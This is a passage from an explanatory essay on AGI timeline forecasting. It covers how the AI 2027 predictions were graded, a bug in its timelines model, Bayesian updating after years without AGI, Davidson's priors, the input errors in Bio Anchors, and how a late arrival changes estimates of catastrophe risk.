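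Another problem is that a low score can come mainly from a revised starting estimate. *Uplift*, the speedup that AI gives to AI research, scored only 17%. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping, and less because of the rate of improvement.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, it would still be about as fast as Kokotajlo's original AGI median of 2028 implied, and faster than Lifland's median of 2031 implied. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, a range that includes 2028 and ends well before 2031. The authors' adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, which is still before Lifland's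 date.

In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put AI progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the group dropped older predictions from the average, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had done badly. The biggest error was now in a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI. The scenario's early 2026 chapter, about automated coding, held up well, but its mid-2026 chapter did not, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort.

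The forecasters graded themselves and chose both the measures and how to average the results. They published a spreadsheet with each prediction and its result, so others can redo the grading with different choices. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong pointed out that nobody can grade a prediction that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The grades therefore test the scenario's predicted speed but almost none of its account of the danger.

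The pace of progress should also be compared with what other forecasters predicted. Forecasters in a separate survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%, so the *AI 2027* team was not the only one to expect too much. The same forecasters predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies actually earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that overshooting shouldn't change the views of forecasters as a group very much. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so a low score counts somewhat against their view. But some people have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability, and slow benchmark progress doesn't support that view.

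### A good date from a bad model

In June 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal argued that the model behind the superhuman-coder dates was badly built, whatever date it produced. Lifland and his colleagues answered in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. One dispute concerned a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland had given this kind of growth a 45% probability. If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then infinitely many doublings take a finite time:

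t + td + td² + … = t / (1 − d)

With the model's values of 4.5 months and 0.9, the formula gives 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, even before counting any help from AI in research. The current horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so AI that could handle only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as AI that could handle 15-minute tasks.

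The authors replied that doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. This answers the objection about nanosecond horizons, but it answers the broader complaint less well, because the end date still depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows well. If d is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the 45 months become 90 and the curve reaches infinity in 2032. The authors agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the past data, but they stood by faster-than-exponential growth and later thought it deserved a probability above 45%. They argued that AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which it can reach with finite computing and algorithms only if growth speeds up.

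Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past poorly, even implying that AI had once slowed research down. The forecasters traced this to a bug. They had assumed that AI multiplied the speed of progress by about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway through, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Fixing the bug alone moved the median by nine months. With the other corrections, most prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median from the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

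If a superhuman coder did arrive in August 2027, the original median would look perfect and the corrected one would be more than two years late, so the version with the bug would score better. Because errors can cancel out, a single arrival date tests the published probabilities but only weakly tests the reasoning behind them. One large error can also spoil a forecast that is otherwise close. The Bio Anchors report, an earlier forecast, was close on spending and chip prices but so wrong on algorithmic progress that its date was wrong too. Checking intermediate predictions and running the model on past data can expose such errors before the AI arrives.

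The fault in the model affected Lifland's overall forecast less. He had moved his median to 2030, later than his models' dates of 2027 and 2028, partly because he suspected the models had undiscovered mistakes. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to right than the model's date. A fair record therefore scores a forecaster's model and final judgment separately.

Titotal also objected that people shouldn't base major decisions on a model with so little support. The authors replied that someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about AGI, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. The size of their correction suggests how far people could rely on the model. The model was some evidence that 2027 was possible, but a plan that made sense at 55% but not at 30% would have depended on bugs and weaknesses that the authors later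 fixed.

### Forecasts of late arrival fail last

Today's failed AGI forecasts were all too early, because a forecast can't be shown to be too late until AGI arrives. Imagine 40 forecasters who each name a different year from 2021 to 2060. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, six of them have failed, all because they expected it too soon. If it then arrives in 2030, nine were too early, one was right and 30 were too late, but none of those 30 counted as failures in 2026.

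Published forecasts will become checkable in the same order. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of that name, lists AGI forecasts ranging from the end of 2026 (Elon Musk) to 2040 (the median in a survey of AI researchers). Musk's prediction can fail within months, while the survey's median could look much too late only if AGI arrived well before 2040.

Forecasters also tend to abandon late forecasts before the predicted dates arrive, so those dates don't appear in lists of failed predictions. According to the scorecard, expert medians moved 27 years earlier in six years, from about 2060 to 2033. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, with slightly more than a 10% chance by 2036. He moved it to 2050 in 2022, after progress on two benchmarks was much faster than he and other forecasters had predicted. By April 2025 he had moved it to 2031.

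Likelihood ratios avoid this bias because they weight each year without AGI by how much more probable one forecast made it than the other. If one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet, and another gives it 1%, a year without AGI favors the second by a factor of 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. Ten such years in a row favor the second by a factor of 2.6. If AGI then arrives in the eleventh year, that year favors the first forecaster by a factor of 10, and the whole record favors the first by nearly 4. It was still right to lean toward the second forecaster after ten years, as long as nobody treated a ratio of 2.6 as conclusive.

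A near deadline makes a forecast easier to test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about a 6% chance to the AI company Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by then, but credits the company for predicting at all. If we read Anthropic's prediction as a 60% probability, a miss would favor the critic's 6% forecast by a factor of about 2.4 (0.94 / 0.40), and success would favor Anthropic's by a factor of 10 (0.60 / 0.06). The critic also wished that Anthropic had made intermediate predictions. Intermediate predictions are even more valuable from people who expect AGI in 2060, because otherwise there is little to check for decades.

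Shorter-range forecasts do sometimes underestimate the pace of AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made forecasts for the year in mid-January, and by early March its figure for the time horizon on software tasks already looked too low.

### When people disagree about whether it has arrived

The same author had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. When AI systems began proving new theorems, he decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but when he looked more closely, he found the case ambiguous. It is even harder to tell whether a forecast of AGI has failed.

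A company might release a model that answers nearly every question correctly on a well-known reasoning test using the company's own software, but far fewer using the test's standard software. Some people would call the model AGI because of the first score, and others would disagree because of the second. Neither score could show whether the model is AGI to a forecaster who defines AGI as AI that outperforms professionals in every office job.

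The best protection against a disputed outcome is to name a judge in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it asked when most of its own panel would agree that AGI exists. If no judge was named, a scorer can weight the score under each answer by the probability that the answer is right. Suppose that in mid-2028 people dispute whether a superhuman coder exists, and a neutral reader thinks there is a 20% chance that one does. FutureSearch's expected Brier score is then 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.8 × 0.03, or 0.16, and Jurkovic's is 0.25 whichever answer is right. Jurkovic has the better (lower) expected score only if the reader puts the chance above one in three.

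Forecasters can also change the milestone. The AI Futures Project now predicts when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning AI that the leading company would keep using for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers. Lifland considers this milestone somewhat easier than a superhuman coder, so an automated coder arriving in 2028 wouldn't show that his 2030 median for a superhuman coder was too late.

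Conditions attached to a forecast can also prevent a verdict. The April 2025 forecasts assumed no catastrophe, no major supply chain disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. It was unclear whether the group's later forecasts allowed for such slowdowns. Their supplementary materials implied that they did, but some members explicitly made no allowance for them. In August 2026 the group announced that it would predict what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If a treaty stopped AI development in 2027, nobody could fairly count the absence of a superhuman coder in 2030 against the April 2025 forecasts. After a six-month pause, a scorer could extend every deadline by six months and judge the forecasts as before, provided that work on AI actually stopped.

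## How should the arrival date be revised after a miss?

Each year that ends without AGI rules out part of a forecaster's timeline. The probability she gave to that year now belongs to the dates that remain, and if she has learned nothing else, she should share it out in proportion. Let F(t) be the probability she originally gave to arrival by date t. If AGI hasn't arrived by date s, her new probability of arrival by t is

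(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance by 2040, 65% by 2050, 75% by 2060 and 90% by 2100. If 2040 ends without AGI, the remaining outcomes had a total probability of 50%, so she doubles the probability of each. She now gives 30% by 2050, 50% by 2060 and 80% by 2100. Her median has moved from 2040 to 2060, and her probability that AGI comes after 2100 or never has grown from 10% to 20%.

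### Three shapes of timeline

How far the date moves depends on the *hazard rate*, the probability that the AI arrives in the next year if it has not arrived yet. The table compares three invented timelines before and after ten years without the AI arriving. In the rising case, the forecaster spread her probability evenly over twenty years. In the falling case, the hazard rate is 1/10 in the first year, 1/11 in the second, 1/12 in the third, and so on.

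| Chance of arrival in the next year | Median wait at the start | Median wait after ten quiet years | Median date moves later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 10% | 7 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Rising from 5% to 10% | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Falling from 10% to 5% | 9 years | 19 years | 20 years |

With a constant hazard rate, the expected arrival date moves one year later for each year that passes without AGI. With a rising rate, the date still moves later, but the remaining wait shrinks. A rising rate suits someone who thinks AGI needs a known amount of work and that the work is getting done. A falling rate suits someone who takes each year without AGI as a sign that it is harder than she thought.

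Real timelines can combine these shapes. In Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's timeline, AGI has a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029. If it doesn't, the chance that it arrives in the next presidential term is 35/72, or 49%, and if that term passes too, the chance for the following one is 13/37, or 35%. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2029, the median would move from 2030 to early 2033, which would then be about four years away. If it still hasn't arrived by January 2033, the median would move to the early 2040s, roughly doubling the wait.

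Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, told a reader that another year of data should, on average, make its forecasts more certain. But the group might become less confident if AI looks further off. The probability would then spread over more years in the late tail, when computing power and research staff would also be growing more slowly.

### When a sliding date is irrational

A forecaster whose predicted date keeps moving later may not be making a mistake. Her current probability of an event must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. If she expected next year's evidence to raise her probability on average, she would have a reason to raise it today.

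The rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed year, such as 2035. Suppose that at the start of 2027 she puts the hazard rate at a constant 10% a year, which gives AGI a 61% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. A year later, there is a 10% chance that AGI has arrived, in which case her probability is 100%, and a 90% chance that it hasn't, in which case her probability is 57%. The average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 57%, or 61%, as the rule requires. She will probably lower her estimate slightly, but the small chance of a large increase balances this.

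Her median arrival date is 2033, and it will be 2034 if 2027 passes without AGI. She can consistently predict that shift with 90% confidence, because her current median doesn't have to equal the probability-weighted average of her possible future medians. Her mean does have to satisfy that rule, and it still moves from 2036 to 2037 if 2027 passes without AGI. There is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in 2027, and 0.1 × 2027 + 0.9 × 2037 = 2036. The shift looks suspicious only because we see it in the cases where AGI didn't arrive.

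She would be wrong to keep her probability for 2035 at 61% after several quiet years with no new evidence of faster progress. We can also use the same rule to spot forecasters who react too slowly to good evidence, although one person's record rarely proves that they do. If we treat transformative AI and AGI as the same milestone, Lifland's probability for 2036 rose from about 10% in 2021 to 20% in 2022 and over 50% by April 2025.

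For a well-calibrated forecaster, the chance of such a rise is at most one in five. Only 10% of events that start at 10% should happen, and half of those that later reach 50% should happen, so at most 20% can reach 50%. Lifland's record is therefore unusual, but it is weak evidence that he should have updated sooner.

### Quiet years as evidence between models

A forecaster who is unsure how hard AGI is to build should also revise her view of its difficulty as the years pass. Suppose she gives equal weight to a fast model, in which AGI has a 30% chance of arriving each year, and a slow model, in which the chance is 5%. Overall, she gives AGI a 17.5% chance of arriving in the first year.

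The probability of three quiet years in a row is 0.7³, or 34%, under the fast model and 0.95³, or 86%, under the slow model. She began with equal weights, so the fast model's new weight is 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.86), about 29%. Her probability for the next year is then 0.29 × 30% + 0.71 × 5%, or 12%.

| Quiet years so far | Weight on the fast model | Chance in the next year | Median wait from then |
|---|---|---|---|
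| 0 | 50% | 17.5% | 5 years |
| 1 | 42% | 15.6% | 6 years |
| 3 | 29% | 12.1% | 8 years |
| 5 | 18% | 9.5% | 10 years |
| 10 | 5% | 6.1% | 13 years |

Each model has a constant hazard rate, but the forecaster's rate falls because she is losing confidence in the fast model. After three years without AGI, her median arrival date is six years later than it was at the start. If she had kept the weights at 50% each, she would still give AGI a 17.5% chance of arriving each year, however long it failed to appear.

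Starting weights matter for a long time. Someone who began with 80% on the fast model would still have 62% on it after three quiet years, and would put a 20% chance on arrival in the next year. Quiet years count only against models that made arrival likely in those years. If two models both gave AGI almost no chance before 2035, quiet years before then provide almost no evidence about which is right, even if one has a median of 2037 and the other a median of 2080.

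### Davidson's count of failures

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) developed this kind of reasoning into a full forecast. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if she had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort went into the field and that AGI hadn't arrived. He defined AGI as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

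Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. If the forecaster gives the first trial a chance of 1/N, then after n failures her chance for the next one is

1 / (N + n/v)

The smaller v is, the faster a forecaster's estimate drops after failures. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With v at 1, it takes N failures to halve an original chance of 1 in N, so someone who expected AGI to be easy learns quickly and someone who expected it to be hard learns slowly.

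A traditional choice, *Laplace's rule of succession*, sets N at 2 and v at 1. After 64 years without AGI from 1956, it gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected it because it implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in its first year of research and a 91% chance within ten. He instead looked at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. He settled on a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure.

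If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, the 64 failures lower it only to 1/364, which leaves a 4% chance that AGI arrives between then and 2036. A starting chance of 1/10 would have fallen to 1/74. Davidson concludes that a long record of failure is good evidence against very short timelines but can't by itself justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone who puts it that low must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

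Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 doubled to 8% when he counted growth in research labor instead, and rose to about 15% when he counted growth in the computation used to train AI. He also tried treating 2000 as the start of serious research, because earlier computers were too weak. That removes most of the failures and raises the estimates of anyone who thinks AGI is fairly easy.

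Davidson combined these versions by giving each a starting weight and then adjusting the weights as in the two-model example. If someone starts with equal weights on first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the years without AGI up to 2020 change those weights to 7%, 36% and 56%. Her chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal. The hypotheses can also include AGI being impossible. Someone who gave that a starting weight of 20%, and the rest to a first-year chance of 1/10, would by 2020 have put the probability that AGI is impossible at two-thirds. Davidson takes this as a reason to reject such high first-year chances.

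His overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if there was no AGI by 2025. Most of a drop like that can come from having fewer years left. In the calendar-year version with a first-year chance of 1/300, five more years without AGI reduce the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/369, but the chance by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.9% because five of the sixteen years have passed.

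A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the framework, objected that there is no clear "first trial" to which a sensible probability could be assigned. Davidson answers that the trials needn't be real, because the results depend on the distribution they produce over the total effort AGI will require. A different way of producing a similar distribution would give similar results. A more serious limitation, which he acknowledges, is that the framework leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. The 4.6% is therefore a starting point that assumes no knowledge of modern AI systems, which makes it a poor estimate for anyone who has seen one.

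### Finding the input that failed

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Bio Anchors* erred in the other direction. She estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, using biological comparisons such as the computation in a human brain or in all animal brains over evolutionary history. She then estimated how fast AI companies would reach that level by using more computation and finding algorithms that use it more efficiently. Growth in computation multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency is growth in *effective compute*.

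Her median date was in the early 2050s. Scott Alexander's 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten) estimates that her model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect. The forecast will miss outright only if AGI arrives that early, but we can already compare the forecast's inputs with what happened.

The review relies on John Crox's comparison of Cotra's figures, and those of a later model by Davidson, with measurements by Epoch AI. The forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, but the improvement was about 200%. Their figures implied that computation itself would grow 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3), and it actually grew 3.6-fold.

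A simplified calculation shows how much each error matters. It assumes that AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020 and that growth stays constant.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years needed | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Only computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

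Cotra's own median was about a decade later than the date in the first row, but these dates still show that algorithms were the main problem. Correcting algorithms alone moves the date about nine years, compared with about four for correcting computation alone. Crox's own recalculation put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and moved its median from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress for AGI, partly because researchers can't optimize directly for a system nobody has built. That adjustment explains less than a third of the error, measured as a ratio, because even 1.7-fold is far below the actual 3-fold. The larger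 problem was that matching an old image-recognition system was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones.

Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had suspected in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also criticized her for using single values for such inputs. If she had used a range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold improvement a year, the simplified model would have produced dates from 2033 to 2042, a spread wide enough to show that she should spend more time on this input.

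### Repair or replacement

Repairing an input makes sense if someone can measure it without knowing when AGI arrives, and if the rest of the model has held up. Both are largely true of Bio Anchors. Epoch measured algorithmic progress directly, so Crox didn't have to pick a number that produced a believable date. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices. Her biological comparisons are harder to check, but Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

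A forecaster should replace the model if the quantities in it have stopped tracking progress, or if it needs a new exception for every surprise. Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected a new kind of AI to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, but Alexander argues that this hasn't happened. He counts only one relevant break in the trends since 2020, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering, and thinks it too small to matter on a scale of a trillion. He may be too generous to the model, because the gain came from computation used after training, which Cotra's model doesn't count. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls it increasingly doubtful that one figure for training computation can determine what an AI can do.

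Alexander also points out that the corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion. This is weaker support than it seems, because people who now expect AGI around 2030 have seen the same rapid progress that was used to correct the model. The corrected model should get credit for accurate new predictions, not for agreeing with these forecasters.

Sometimes a forecast should track a different quantity after a miss. The AI Futures Project first estimated when an automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 the group added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives programmers, and gave uplift the most weight.

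Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. The group made this change before it had missed any date, because it had found a target easier to define.

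### Moving the date before the deadline

Kokotajlo and Lifland have repeatedly changed their median dates for AGI since *AI 2027* came out, although none of the dates had passed. The table lists these medians. Their April 2026 medians are approximate because the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported a shift of about a year and a half.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
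|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Errors in the model; signs that AI could slow programmers down; no large jump in ability |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The completed model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; more useful coding agents |

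Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that AI time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days. He had seen a reasonable case for much faster progress, with horizons reaching eight hours by August, but that hadn't happened. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with him and moved his median arrival date to the end of 2029.

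Above-trend progress can still push a forecast date later if it falls short of a jump the forecaster thought possible. Suppose she gives 30% weight to a very fast model and the rest to an ordinary one. The fast model puts the chance of the jump by August at 60% and the chance of AGI by 2028 at 60%. The ordinary model puts them at 5% and 15%. When August passes without the jump, more than three years before the deadline, she lowers her weight on the fast model from 30% to 15% and her probability of AGI by 2028 from 28.5% to 22%.

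In April 2026, the evidence favored an earlier date. Horizons were growing faster on a new version of METR's tests, and new models had kept up the pace. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. If an automated coder is ten doublings away, Kokotajlo's change brings its arrival forward by 15 months. He also lowered the horizon it would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had just impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. Others can check the measurements behind the doubling time, but the lower requirement is a personal judgment.

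Outside forecasters moved less. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes how the AI 2027 team drifted toward FutureSearch's later dates during 2025 and then "snapped back". The update's author moved his own date for a superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031. Some of his reasons, such as the US government's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, support the scenario's account of politics more than its predicted pace of AI progress.

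Even a forecast for the end of the year may need revision within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at 50% reliability would reach 24 hours by December, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by early March she expected more than 100 hours. Growth from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so she also relied on the results for individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once.

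But she still gave AI about a 10% chance of fully automating AI research by the end of the year. Other forecasters had called that figure a bit high in January, and after the new evidence she thought it was about right. Writing software is only part of research, so a large surprise about software justified a smaller change in the expected date of full automation.

### What the 2025 survey could and couldn't show

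The AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. According to Epoch AI, the group's median forecasts nearly matched the results on a test of machine-learning research (1.1 predicted, 1.13 achieved) and on very hard mathematics problems (40% and 41%). The forecasts were too low for computer use (60% and 73%) and cybersecurity (62% and 82%).

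People who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. The year's results therefore gave forecasters little reason to switch from one group's timeline to the other's.

The largest error concerned the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion when the median forecast was $16 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, although OpenAI and Anthropic alone were making about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Revenue grew 4.8-fold from the correct figure, while the forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the outdated one. Measured as ratios, about half of the error came from the starting figure and half from growth. Only the growth error suggests that AI is becoming useful faster than people expected, so a forecaster who attributed the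 whole error to faster progress would move her dates too far.

### A surprise in November 2026

In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. At a 5% cut-off, that counts as a miss, with the speedup arriving earlier than forecast.

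They kept their model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate, just as a forecaster discards the years that have passed. In the remaining futures, the median date was February 2027 for a *superhuman AI researcher*, which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. When they also required the speedup to have been 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most of the futures they had kept. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They all now expect the milestone in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland's previous median was about 2030.

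Discarding futures this way assumes that the model is basically sound, and a surprise of this size is evidence that it might not be. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and thought the speedup had a 30% chance of occurring if it was and a 4% chance if the model was sound. After seeing the speedup, she should raise the chance that the model was badly wrong to about 45%. The group looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion, so the simpler extrapolations deserve considerable weight.

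The method also treats METR's estimate as exact, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speedup between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. At 1.3, AI's share would be about 1.24, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Instead of keeping only the futures with a speedup of 1.7, the forecasters could have weighted each future by how likely METR's estimate would be in it, which would have moved the date less.

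Other evidence from inside AI companies points to slower progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data on its own staff's real work. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. The two findings could both be true, since they concern different companies and Naam measures task length rather than the pace of research. But a forecaster who revises her date on METR's estimate alone leaves out evidence that should move it later.

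*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thinks many people were right to move their dates earlier but should have done so months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the acceleration. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that the acceleration was at least 1.5-fold. Forecasters had reason to discount a company's claims about itself, but not to ignore them. Anyone who gave that estimate partial weight would have moved their date in September and had less to revise in November.

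## What should a miss do to the outcome estimate?

When a forecaster moves her AGI arrival date after a miss, her overall risk estimate changes automatically, because the new timeline gives more weight to some arrival periods and less to others. If AGI is late because it is harder to build than she thought, takeoff may also be slower, which changes the risk in every period. And if the assumptions behind the wrong date also produced her risk estimate, the miss is a reason to trust both less.

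The dates and the lessons about the world both enter the sum over periods. With E standing for the evidence from the miss, it becomes

P(O | E) = Σₜ P(Aₜ | E) × P(O | Aₜ, E)

The new dates change P(Aₜ | E), and what she has learned about the world changes P(O | Aₜ, E). Her reliability matters when she, or someone who relies on her, decides how far to believe the numbers that go into the formula, but it isn't a term in the formula.

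### Three quiet years

Take the forecaster who gave equal weight to a fast model, with a 30% chance of AGI each year, and a slow model, with a 5% chance. Three years without AGI cut her weight on the fast model to 29%. Suppose she thinks AGI carries a 40% risk of catastrophe if the fast model is right, because takeoff would then be fast too, and a 15% risk if the slow model is right. Her estimate of catastrophe risk given AGI starts at 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 15%, or 27.5%. After the three years, it falls to 0.29 × 40% + 0.71 × 15%, or about 22%.

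The fall in her estimate equals the weight that moved between the models (21 points) times the difference in their risks (25 points). If both models had the same risk, her estimate would stay at 27.5% however long AGI took. With risks of 40% and 15%, it can't drop below 15%, and after ten years without AGI it would be about 16%.

A late arrival can also raise the risk estimate. Someone who accepts Forethought's argument that current training methods may be unusually safe could put the risk at 15% if AGI comes soon from those methods, and at 40% if it comes later from new ones. Three years without AGI would raise her estimate of the risk given AGI from 27.5% to 33%. The table compares the three sets of beliefs. Its last two columns give the risk of a catastrophe within ten years of the start, assuming that any catastrophe follows quickly after AGI.

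| Risk if fast model is right / slow model is right | Risk given AGI, at the start | After three quiet years | If AGI arrives in the first year | Risk within the ten years, at the start | After three quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 15% | 27.5% | 22% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| 27.5% / 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 19% | 13% |
| 15% / 40% | 27.5% | 33% | 19% | 15% | 13% |

The ten-year risk falls in every row, because three of the ten years have passed without AGI. In the bottom row it falls even though the forecaster now thinks AGI is more dangerous.

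These numbers also assume that the conditions the fast model depends on held during the three years. If a financial crisis had stopped most AI spending, even someone who believed the fast model wouldn't have expected AGI in those years. The forecaster's weights would then stay near 50% each, and her risk estimate near 27.5%.

### When AI comes early

If AGI arrives in the first year, the weight on the fast model rises to 86%, because that model made the arrival six times as likely as the slow one did. With risks of 40% under the fast model and 15% under the slow one, her estimate rises from 27.5% to 36%. A first year without AGI would lower it only to 25.6%. The two results, weighted by her 17.5% chance of arrival that year, average 27.5%, as they must for a consistent forecaster.

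The surprise is usually that AI passes some milestone early, while AGI is still ahead and people have time to react. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, held in April and May 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100, and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave the reaction of policymakers and the public as their reason. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI development now looked more achievable. A forecaster who accounts for early progress but ignores the response to it will raise her risk estimate too much.

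### Counting the same evidence twice

Before the three years without AGI, the forecaster with risks of 40% and 15% could have divided her forecast by arrival period. She gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving within three years, with an average risk of 35.5% if it did, and a 60% chance of arriving later or never, with a risk of 22% if it did arrive. Three years without AGI rule out the early period, so her estimate of the risk given AGI becomes 22%.

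This is the same 22% that she got by changing the weights on the models. Her risk for the later period already allowed for AGI being more likely to be late if the slow model is right. If she eliminated the early period and then lowered her weight on the fast model again because AGI was late, she would count the same three years twice and get about 18%.

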